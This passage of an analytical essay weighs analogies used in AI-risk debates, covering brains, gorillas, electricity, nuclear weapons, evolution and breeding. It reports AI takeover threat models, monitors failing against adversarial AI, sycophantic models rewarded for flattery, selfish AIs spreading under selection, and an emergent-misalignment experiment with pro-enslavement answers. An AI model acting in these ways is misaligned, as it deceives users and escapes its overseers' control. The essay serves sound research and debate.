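Even a weak analogy can support some conclusions. An existence proof, for example, is a known instance which shows that something is possible, but not that it is likely elsewhere. The human brain is an existence proof of general intelligence. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts, and can learn chess, French or plumbing, so the claim that no physical object could do this is false.

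Extending the conclusion to machines requires assuming that these abilities don't depend on living cells. Few AI researchers doubt this, and for some abilities they no longer need the brain as evidence, since AI systems already prove theorems and write programs. The brain's existence also doesn't show that anything much more intelligent than a person is possible. Defenders argue separately that the brain is unlikely to be the best that physics allows, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips run through billions of cycles. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on facts about what limits brains and chips rather than on the mere existence of brains.

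The brain gives no date either. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone flew an aeroplane in 1903. In 2020 Cotra tried to get a forecast out of biology by estimating how much computation it took to produce human intelligence. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then about thirty years of life, or 10⁹ seconds, comes to

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Including the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors raises the estimate to about 10⁴¹, which is 10¹⁷ times the first figure. We can't tell from the brain which figure, if either, developers have to match.

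As an existence proof, the brain can encourage people to keep looking for a method, but it doesn't show which method would work. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and the procedure developers use to adjust artificial neural networks is probably not how brains learn.

Motives are the most important difference between people and machines for arguments about danger. People want food, company and status because of their evolution and upbringing, and a machine with the same abilities might lack these motives. A common reply is that any capable system must pursue goals, and that power helps with almost any goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a collection of objections to the argument that AI threatens human existence, points out that "goal-directedness" is a vague term. The systems businesses favour may be goal-directed in one sense without having what the collection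 calls "a zealous drive to control the universe". For example, a program that rebooks cancelled flights pursues a goal, but it needn't seek power beyond that task.

The comparison with people also offers some reassurance. Most people are generally intelligent, make plans and never try to seize power over everyone else, so a mind like that is possible. This doesn't show that AI developers would produce one, just as the existence of tyrants doesn't show that developers would produce a tyrant.

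### Gorillas and chimpanzees

Russell's gorillas and Carlsmith's chimpanzees are meant to fill part of this gap by showing what can happen between a more capable species and a less capable one. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people decide. Carlsmith attributes this to human intelligence and the culture and technology people have built up. He infers that creating agents much more intelligent than us would be playing with fire.

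He lists several differences and doubts. Besides noting that chimpanzees never came to control mice, he points out that human control over other species has limits. Rats thrive in cities whose governments have spent decades trying to get rid of them. Gorillas are easier to endanger because they are large, need a lot of forest and usually have one baby every four years or more. People are more like gorillas than rats in those respects.

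Carlsmith also says it is debatable whether intelligence best explains human control. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time people were no great threat to gorillas. Later generations had farms, guns and chainsaws, and numbered in the billions, though they were probably not much more intelligent as individuals. If accumulated knowledge and numbers explain the control, the comparison with AI becomes harder to interpret. AI systems might accumulate knowledge very quickly, since developers can run as many copies of a trained system as their computers allow. But people would start with their own technology, laws and armies, which gorillas never had.

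Carlsmith gives more weight to the control people will have over how they build AI. If developers can shape a system's goals as reliably as breeders shaped the golden retriever, the comparison with gorillas is much weaker.

The economist Robin Hanson instead compares AIs to intelligent people, who could in principle band together against everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. AIs might likewise have no reason to unite against humans. This is a good objection to stories in which all the machines form one side, but the gorillas lost their forest to farmers, loggers and hunters who weren't united and often competed with each other. Hanson's comparison also has the advantage that intelligent people live under the same laws as their neighbours and trade with them, as AIs might with us. His critics doubt that those laws would still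 protect people if AIs held most of the real power.

The comparison with gorillas therefore supports only the conclusion that one species can come to depend on a more capable one that bears it no ill will. We can infer little from it about how often this happens. Control is rare across all pairs of species in which one is more intelligent. Crows don't control pigeons, for example, and dolphins don't control cod. But if we count only species with advanced technology, the only case is humans, who did come to control less intelligent species.

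### Surface likeness and shared causes

Yudkowsky, who is among the most alarmed writers on AI, has long been suspicious of analogies himself. In 2008 he criticised people who expected artificial neural networks to become intelligent because, like the brain, they had many simple units working in parallel. He asked why they compared the networks to a human brain and not an earthworm's. An earthworm's neurons also work in parallel, so that resemblance can't be what makes people intelligent. He concluded that a surface likeness supports no conclusion unless the two things also share underlying causes, which is close to Hesse's causal condition.

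Neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems. Their success doesn't vindicate the argument he criticised, because the small networks of the time resembled the brain in the same way and could do very little. But it shows that refuting an analogy is no evidence that its conclusion is false. Researchers who took the resemblance as a reason to keep experimenting benefited, as Schaumann did when he took the curled tails of his mice as a reason for further tests.

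Yudkowsky's comparisons have to meet his own standard. Barnett quotes him comparing an AI to an unseen actress who is playing a character for now. An actress has wishes that differ from her character's because she was a person before she took the part. For the comparison to support a prediction, a trained model would need something similar, such as aims that persist whichever character it is playing. Only research on models could establish that they have something like this inside them.

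### Weighing several comparisons together

A forecaster can draw analogies from more than one source. In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed forecasting the behaviour of future AI from several "anchors". These include current AI systems, humans, and the ideal optimiser of philosophical thought experiments, which pursues its objective by whatever means work best. Each anchor is misleading in some cases. In 2018, for example, language models usually needed thousands of examples to learn a new task, and a forecaster who looked only at them might have expected that to continue. People often need only a few examples, and by 2020 the language model GPT-3 could sometimes learn from a few as well.

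Leong similarly, but more simply, suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible alternative and explaining which is closer to AI and why. Cotra would then have had to discuss the golden retriever analogy. Her interviewer did raise an alternative, that AI is a tool like Google Maps, but Barnett thought it too weak because few well-informed optimists believe it.

Using several comparisons reduces error only if they go wrong in different ways. Suppose we average n estimates, each with a typical error of σ and no shared bias, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average is

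σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

With four independent comparisons, ρ is zero and the error falls by half. If ρ is 0.8, it falls by only about 8%. The analogies to gorillas, chimpanzees and a lion cub are probably close to a single comparison, since all of them leave out the fact that developers choose how to train an AI. Steinhardt's three anchors are more varied, which is the main attraction of his proposal. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give each anchor, and two people who choose different weights may disagree as much as if each had used a single analogy.

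### Analogies as weak evidence

One of Barnett's readers proposed a rule that might satisfy both sides. Under this rule, people may use analogies freely but should treat them as weak evidence, ranked below models and reference classes. They may answer one analogy with another, as long as the discussion soon turns to how each resembles AI in the respects that matter. The reader added that reference classes and analogies differ in degree, and that if people can easily propose rival reference classes for the same question, they are just exchanging analogies.

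Barnett could accept nearly all of this, since he already allows analogies as evidence after a search for all the relevant cases. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it too without changing their minds about extinction from AI, for which they find no suitable model or reference class. A strict follower of Hume might count some analogies as no evidence at all, at least where nobody knows whether the likeness is relevant.

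Defenders of analogy have more to lose from a norm against it, and one reader worried that such a norm would discourage people from using analogies even where they help. The norm also needs an exception for existence proofs. The brain is conclusive evidence that matter can be generally intelligent, so no model should take precedence over it on that point.

The rule also wrongly ranks evidence by its form. Galileo's comparison of the moon with the earth was better evidence than most models, because he knew how light behaves in both places. Carlsmith's six premises are a model of sorts, but he had to estimate their probabilities by judgement. If a forecaster settles on 40% for one of them mainly by analogy with gorillas, multiplying that figure by five others doesn't make it better evidence than the analogy. Critics and defenders would do better to rank an argument by how much is known about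 the connection it relies on, whether its author calls it a model or an analogy.

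## The view that AI is not radically unprecedented

Most critics and defenders of analogy agree that advanced AI would be new enough to make familiar comparisons risky. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject numerical estimates of extinction risk, disagree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, and that we can use the history of such technologies to predict roughly what will happen. Since they count electricity as normal, they still expect AI to cause large changes, but ones that take decades and that people can steer.

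### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, application and adoption. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products that apply it to particular jobs. Finally, people and firms adopt the products and change how they work. Because these stages are separate, invention can be rapid while working life hardly changes.

Electricity is the main example used to support this view. The economic historian Paul David found that nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had hardly affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and supervising workers differently. Firms had to learn by trial and error what worked in each industry.

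The analogy between AI and electricity has the vertical relation that Reid's planets lacked. Reorganising work is slow, which delayed the gains from electricity, and organisations that adopt AI have to reorganise too. Safety checks slow them further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves.

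Counting users can also exaggerate adoption, because people with access to AI may rarely use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. These figures are now old, but the distinction between access and use still applies.

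The guide calls its thesis "almost tautological" because it amounts to little more than the claim that AI affects society through a long chain of human decisions. But a claim that weak can't support a forecast that AI's effects will take decades. That forecast depends on whether the factors that slowed the adoption of electricity will slow AI about as much.

### Control without a breakthrough

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without first working out how to give it human values. They would use audits, monitoring, fail-safes that return a faulty system to a safe state, and limits on what each system can access. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators similarly introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading.

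The analogy with electricity gives this conclusion much less support. An electric current doesn't make plans, so we can't learn from the history of electrical safety how to restrain something that does. The argument about control depends on a separate claim, that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. Modern humans are far more powerful than their ancestors because of their tools, not their biology, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be another such tool. They predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their guide, they accept that someone could agree with them about the economy but not about control.

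In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply their historical comparisons to AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but not to whatever comes after it. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. This concedes a good deal to Hume. They also argue that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is an incoherent idea, but that argument does not rest on precedent.

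### Turbojets and recoverable failures

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, compares AI with the turbojet. Engineers made it safe to cross oceans on two-engine jets through decades of refinement, without first working out a theory of safe jet travel.

The Comet, an early jet airliner, shows why refinement worked. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, killing everyone on board. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. The industry could learn from the crashes because it survived them and because metal cracks in a tank much as it does in the air. LeCun's comparison supports a conclusion about advanced AI only if early AI failures are also limited in scale and reveal their causes.

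In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises that guests gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree about the current state of AI and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The two disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

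Yampolskiy compares lasting control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more. But physicists rule out perpetual motion because energy is conserved, and he cites no comparable law against safe software. Aircraft also have faults, but they are safe because engineers design them to survive most of them. His stronger point is that people couldn't learn from a failure that killed everyone.

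### Replies from people who expect rapid progress

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people.

"AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology," a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. It argues that people can consult a language model much as they would a colleague, without first reorganizing their workplace as factories had to do for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which many of the doctors' uses were mundane, such as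 transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures differ mostly because they count different uses.

A more serious reply is that AI companies have the skills to adopt new models immediately and face little regulation. If AI speeds up their research, far more capable systems could arrive before other organisations have adjusted to the current ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even self-improving AI would face external obstacles, such as regulation and the time it takes to run experiments on people. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way.

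The comparison with electricity is weakest here, because a better AI system might help design a new factory and teach people to work in it, which a better dynamo couldn't do. AI could therefore reduce what made electrification slow. Someone would still have to approve the plans, pay for the building and persuade the staff, so the delay might shrink without disappearing.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that audits and monitoring would control a capable adversary. An email provider can rely on its spam filter partly because the filter isn't secretly helping the spammers. An intelligence agency can't assume its employees are loyal, so it vets them as well as locking its doors. The writers accept that control is valuable while AI is near human level, but they think it would eventually fail against systems that want to defeat it. Their comparison assumes that AI could become such an adversary,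 while Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on the assumption that it won't.

### What would distinguish a new kind of thing

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* raises the objection that "normal" is the wrong word for systems that could eventually replace people in much of what they do, even if this took decades. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that depended more on their brains. If machines could do that work too, the earlier transition would be a poor guide to what work people would move to next.

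AI has already taken over some software development. The AI Futures Project cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that AI writes 30% of the company's code. This is Microsoft's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much sooner the company finishes its work. Other tasks in AI research have proved harder to hand over. In 2026, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

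A good test of the disagreement is whether rapid progress inside AI companies starts to change hospitals, courts and factories much faster than earlier technologies did. If it does, the analogy with electricity will have failed where it is best supported. Slow adoption by ordinary firms would not settle the disagreement, because the AI Futures Project also expects some of them to lag behind AI companies. Nor would faster research, because Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in methods were arbitrarily fast.

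Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is hard to test. They discuss a study in which language models tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, and object that people often give to charity voluntarily. The most direct test would be to try to persuade people to do themselves serious harm, which researchers could hardly do.

The prediction about forecasting is easier to test, since AI systems and trained people can forecast the same elections. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, because new forecasters and methods have repeatedly beaten the previous best. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that better data and tools improve people's forecasts too. A fair test would therefore compare AI with trained teams that have such tools. The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside systems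 during tests more directly challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control.

### What the nuclear comparison can support

People who find electricity too mild a comparison often choose nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works point out that both technologies have peaceful and military uses and could do harm on a global scale. They also acknowledge large differences, since AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, and it has far more uses than a bomb.

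Inspection is a promising lesson to draw from nuclear arms control. A bomb needs a kind of uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce, so inspectors can track it. Developers of the most capable AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Baker, in a work Hatz reviews, argues that inspectors could make AI treaties about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they focused on hardware and prepared the methods early. The comparison requires only that both technologies depend on a scarce physical input that somebody can count. However, chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can also copy the model without training it again, which isn't possible with a bomb.

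Other lessons don't require the technologies to be alike. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They infer that a country is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in a rival's lead. Both cases involve governments bargaining with a rival, so the differences between AI and uranium hardly matter. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would probably learn a leading AI laboratory's main ideas, so a laboratory that postponed its safety research until the last moment would have little time to do it.

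Hatz concludes that many uses of the nuclear analogy don't need close similarity between the technologies. This is right, but the technologies must still be alike in the respect that matters for each use, and nuclear history provides only one example of most things. An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would have to monitor software that changes quickly. It would also lack the agreement about danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

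The comparison with nuclear weapons fails as a prediction of how advanced AI would behave. A warhead has no goals, and physicists can calculate when a chain reaction will sustain itself. Nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system would seek power. Hiroshima shows how destructive a technology can be, but it gives no reason to expect an AI system to turn on its developers. The fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is also no reason to expect AI to be safe, because deterrence depends on leaders who fear retaliation, and an AI system might have no such fear.

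### How the choice of source shapes policy

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), including nuclear weapons, electricity, a brain, an alien, a slave, a judge, a pollutant and a "blurry JPEG of the web". Maas argues that such comparisons affect which problems reach lawmakers and which remedies seem natural. If lawmakers think of AI as a product, for example, they will tend to apply product safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development and harms to people's rights.

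A metaphor's effect on people's judgments can be modest. In a 2011 study, participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended policing and punishment more often, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. But a majority in both groups still preferred law enforcement.

In court, the choice of analogy can matter more. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training images. Others replied that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, an analogy that would make copyright infringement harder to establish. Maas writes that in some sense a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems too generous to the collage analogy, because whether a model stores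 copies is a factual question that lawyers can investigate without deciding what AI is like.

The nuclear and normal-technology views also lead to different policies. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon tends to favour nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous systems out of the wrong hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call this brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely on mail filters, browser warnings and staff training rather than on AI models that refuse to write such emails. Resilience works well when people can survive a few failures and improve their defences afterwards. To rely on resilience against an engineered virus, a government would also need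 to know how fast the virus could spread, how soon a vaccine could be ready, and how many people could already make the virus.

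## A test case: what human evolution shows about trained AI

Electricity and nuclear weapons don't want anything, so their history is no guide to what an advanced AI would want. For that question, people often compare AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured those who left more surviving descendants, yet people came to want many other things and now use contraception. The argument is that developers who train an AI to produce one result may likewise get a system that wants something else.

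### From squirrels to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the current version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence. An online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, starts with squirrels. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread. In principle a squirrel could hide nuts because it wanted descendants and understood that it had to eat in winter to have any. But that would take a much more sophisticated brain, and selection produced the simple urge long before it could have produced such a brain.

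Humans evolved a taste for sugar because sweet food usually nourished our ancestors. They knew nothing about nutrition, so a liking for sweetness served as a proxy, a goal that tends to bring about a result without being that result. People later invented sweets, and then sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Contraception similarly separated sex from reproduction.

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. For each of the network's billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), the procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's score, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that raises it. This strengthens whatever improves the score, whether or not the developers intended it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI systems will acquire proxies too, and that a superintelligence pursuing strange ones would kill us as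 a side effect.

Their present-day example is flattery. Training has often rewarded language models for flattering users, and they think the models now have something like a basic urge to do it, even when a user is on the edge of psychosis. However, this may only show that developers rewarded the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that praised users too much, and said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that flatters them is doing what it was rewarded for.

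Yudkowsky and Soares make a better point about the ambiguity of training examples, which fit "do what helps" and "do what makes the person say it helped" equally well. More careful ratings would reduce the problem, but a model could still learn the wrong goal. This is closer to the case of sugar, where liking sweetness and seeking nourishment led to the same meals for a very long time.

### Which likenesses matter

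An asterisk in the table marks each likeness or difference that bears on whether a trained AI would want what its developers intended.

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Both processes favour behaviour that succeeds, whatever motive produces it* | Developers choose what to reward and can change it, while nobody chose reproductive success* |
| Several motives can lead to the same successful behaviour* | Language models learn human concepts from text, while our ancestors had no concept of reproductive success* |
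| New options may appear later that separate the motive from the result* | Developers can test a system in situations they invent and partly inspect its workings* |
| Nobody can read the resulting motives off the genes or the parameters* | Selection changed genes, which built brains that then learned, while gradient descent changes the network directly* |
| Both work through a great many small steps | Brains consist of living cells, and networks run on chips |

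Nobody can predict from a person's DNA how they will behave in many different conditions. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, engineers know even less about how a model's parameters produce its behaviour.

The analogy meets Hesse's causal condition only if whatever separated human desires from reproductive success also operates in AI training. Part of the cause seems to carry over, since gradient descent also adjusts a model according to its results, and an advanced AI would have options that it lacked in training. But squirrels and early humans ended up with proxies largely because they couldn't represent the real goal, whereas a language model can explain reproductive success, or human welfare, better than most people can.

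Someone can understand a goal without wanting it, as a confidence trickster may understand kindness very well. So a trained AI could still end up with the wrong aims, but the explanation would have to be different from the one that works for squirrels.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their conclusion on this analogy alone. They add that some unintended motives will be hard to notice or correct, and that others may appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. They say things would be different if all the problems showed up early and were easy to solve. Soares described the point of the analogy more modestly on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that an AI that mostly does what you want during training might not do anything you'd like once it became more capable.

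### Pope's objections

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that human evolution went as it did for reasons that don't apply to AI. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect it often point out that human civilisation developed rapidly, in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

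Pope starts with the difference between selection and learning. An animal learns throughout its life, and when it dies, what it learned dies with it. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation. He supposes that a human brain makes two adjustments per second, which over a generation of twenty years comes to

2 × 20 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments,

while selection makes one. Culture let people pass some of this learning on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise of civilisation. AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to release, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large network. He accepts that progress could still speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research, but expects a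 smaller jump than culture gave humans.

Pope then applies the same distinction to motives. Selection adjusted brains only indirectly, through genes. Genes build a brain with its own system of rewards, and the brain learns from those rewards. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker have different brains, each of which learned from the beginning in its own surroundings. Pope calls these different "training runs", whereas people usually describe contraception as if one system had learned in the ancestral environment and then misbehaved in the modern one. He therefore sees no reason to expect a single AI to behave well in training and badly afterwards.

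To repeat what happened in evolution, he says, a developer would have to build a second learning process inside the main one and leave human values out of the inner process's objective. The developer would also have to let the inner process do about a billion times as much learning as the main one, without ever supervising it. He compares this to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars sometimes explode, but that gives other manufacturers no information about their own cars.

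Supervision is the most important of these differences. If a man prefers fishing to raising children, natural selection can't change what he enjoys. At most, his genes become a little rarer. A developer who sees a model learning the wrong thing can stop training, change the reward and try again the same afternoon.

Pope's point about training runs is less decisive, because it depends on what we count as the trained system. Each brain starts afresh, but the liking for sugar comes largely from genes that spread when sugar was scarce, and sugar is now plentiful. In that sense, something that evolved in one environment does go wrong in another. The closest counterpart in AI to this inherited liking is the reward that developers choose. On this reading, evolution gives more reason to worry about badly chosen rewards than about an AI that secretly forms its own aims.

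### Replies to Pope

Pope concludes from the landmine example that if we understand why something happened in human evolution, and that cause is absent from AI development, we shouldn't mention evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this rule would also exclude most arguments from reference classes. Pope is right when the explanation is complete, since we have no reason to fear that ordinary hubcaps will explode. But biologists don't fully understand how human motives evolved. Until they do, the human case can still be weak evidence about other processes that select for results.

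Newer AI systems also come a little closer to Pope's conditions than those of 2023. A model that reasons at length before answering, or keeps notes from one task to the next, does a lot of work between parameter updates. But developers can read the reasoning and the notes, so these systems are still far from evolution's complete lack of supervision.

Others deny that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence enormously increased reproductive success. There are now more than eight billion people, which is hard to call a failure if success is measured by reproduction. If intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we might also expect to find the ruins of cities built by other species.

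That success may not last, since more than half of all countries now have birth rates too low to keep their populations steady without immigration. It also doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument is about what people want. An AI that didn't care about human welfare might still promote it for years, as long as that was the easiest way to get something else, but it would become dangerous when it found an easier way.

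Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent is very different from natural selection. In another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the differences make things worse. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and each can be one of four chemicals, which takes two bits to record. That comes to

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes.

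Natural selection had to fit the instructions for building a brain into the genome's limited space, along with those for the rest of the body. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and one suggestion is that making people who really were good friends was a simple way to achieve this. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns in a model, so it could produce a model that imitates friendliness convincingly without being friendly.

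This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to become kind because humans did, but it also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's own analogy to squirrels. Squirrels got a crude urge because natural selection depended so heavily on simple solutions. If gradient descent depends on them much less, squirrels are a worse guide to what it will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend care with biological analogies and warn against generic ones.

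### Breeding instead of evolution

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison, because breeders deliberately choose which traits to encourage. He thinks people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would probably have both qualities across the current range of human ability. He also thinks careful breeding might keep working far beyond that range, though he expects it to break down eventually.

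*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* develops the comparison with dogs. Over some ten thousand years alongside people, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked, and the exceptions were mostly bred for aggression. Developers likewise choose a model's training text and the tasks that earn it a reward.

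In some respects developers have more control than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in response to each batch of examples. Developers can also write a description of the character they want and train a model on it, whereas a dog's genes contain nothing like the idea of what a person would want from a companion.

Human upbringing resembles AI training in another way, since a brain also learns in small, targeted steps. But parents can't redesign what their children find rewarding, which sometimes includes bullying. Developers do choose the reward, as breeders do, so each comparison has a similarity to AI training that the other lacks.

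Breeding also has unintended results. People who selected pugs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe, even though they could examine every litter. A more serious limit of the analogy is that no breeder has produced an animal more intelligent than the breeder. A superintelligence with a dog's motives might love its owners and still replace them with others who were always available to play. Dog breeding therefore supports the claim that people can shape motives quite well, but only in animals they can easily control.

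### MacAskill's criticism of the book

The philosopher William MacAskill, in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts evolution as an illustration of how training works and as evidence that, in unfamiliar situations, a trained system may not do what its trainers wanted. He rejects it as a guide to how hard the problem is, because no one was trying to make creatures that would pursue reproductive success in new environments, whereas AI developers will try to do the equivalent. They can test a system in many environments, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour, and shape it in much finer detail than selection could. They can also study its internal workings to a limited extent and train away any general desire for power.

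Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but doubts these tools will be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He also restates the argument without evolution, saying that training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives that happen to balance out in training, and that present AI systems show signs of such drives. He adds that the drives seem to survive when developers correct a problem, so a model may behave well in English but misbehave when the user switches to Portuguese.

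This version is better because every step is a testable claim about AI. Evolution then adds little to the argument except an explanation of how researchers first noticed the problem. MacAskill replied that even if present methods are insufficient, this doesn't show that further work, with more time and help from AI, would also fail. He has put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, while the book treats disaster as close to certain.

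MacAskill disagrees with the book mainly about how well developers would do if they tried to give an AI a particular goal and watched for mistakes. Evolution can't settle that disagreement, because it had no designer who tried this with a species and failed.

### A theory of selection applied to AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks also appeals to evolution, but he argues from the general conditions for natural selection rather than from a likeness between AI training and human history. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he takes three conditions from biology: the members of a population vary, later members retain traits from earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others because of their traits. Any population that meets these conditions will evolve, whether or not it has genes. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet them, and he predicts that competition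 between companies and between armies will favour AIs that deceive people and gain power.

The conditions seem to hold, at least loosely. Developers release many models, build new ones using the methods and data behind old ones, and drop those that nobody uses. Retention is weaker than in biology, since a developer who dislikes a trait can try to remove it from the next model, whereas an animal can't do this for its young. But the conditions only imply that some traits will spread. To conclude that selfish traits will spread, Hendrycks needs evidence that selfish AIs get copied more.

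Suppose that 1% of AI systems cut corners in a way that makes them look more productive, so users copy them 10% more often than the rest in each round. After 50 rounds, their share would be about 54%. Now suppose that inspectors also find and delete a fraction d of them every round. Their numbers relative to the others then change each round by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − d),

which is less than 1 if d is more than about 9%. Quite a modest rate of detection would reverse the trend. However, inspectors would delete the obvious cheats first, and the survivors might be harder to catch, so d could fall over time.

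Boudry and Friederich make a related objection to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that selection becomes less like natural selection in the wild as people take more control of it, and they compare AI development to domestication. Customers and companies may prefer obedient systems, and competition would then favour obedience. But they agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. His theory is therefore more useful than the contraception story for identifying who decides what gets copied and what they can see when they decide.

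### Experiments on narrow training

Researchers can test part of the argument directly by training a model to do one bad thing and checking what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

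In a comparison experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was just as insecure, but the model didn't become misaligned more generally. The difference apparently came from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

The 20% figure makes the effect look more common than it was. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. They had also deliberately made all the training data bad, and they mostly measured what the model said rather than what it did. But in the version published in *Nature* in 2026, more capable models reached a rate of about 50% in some cases.

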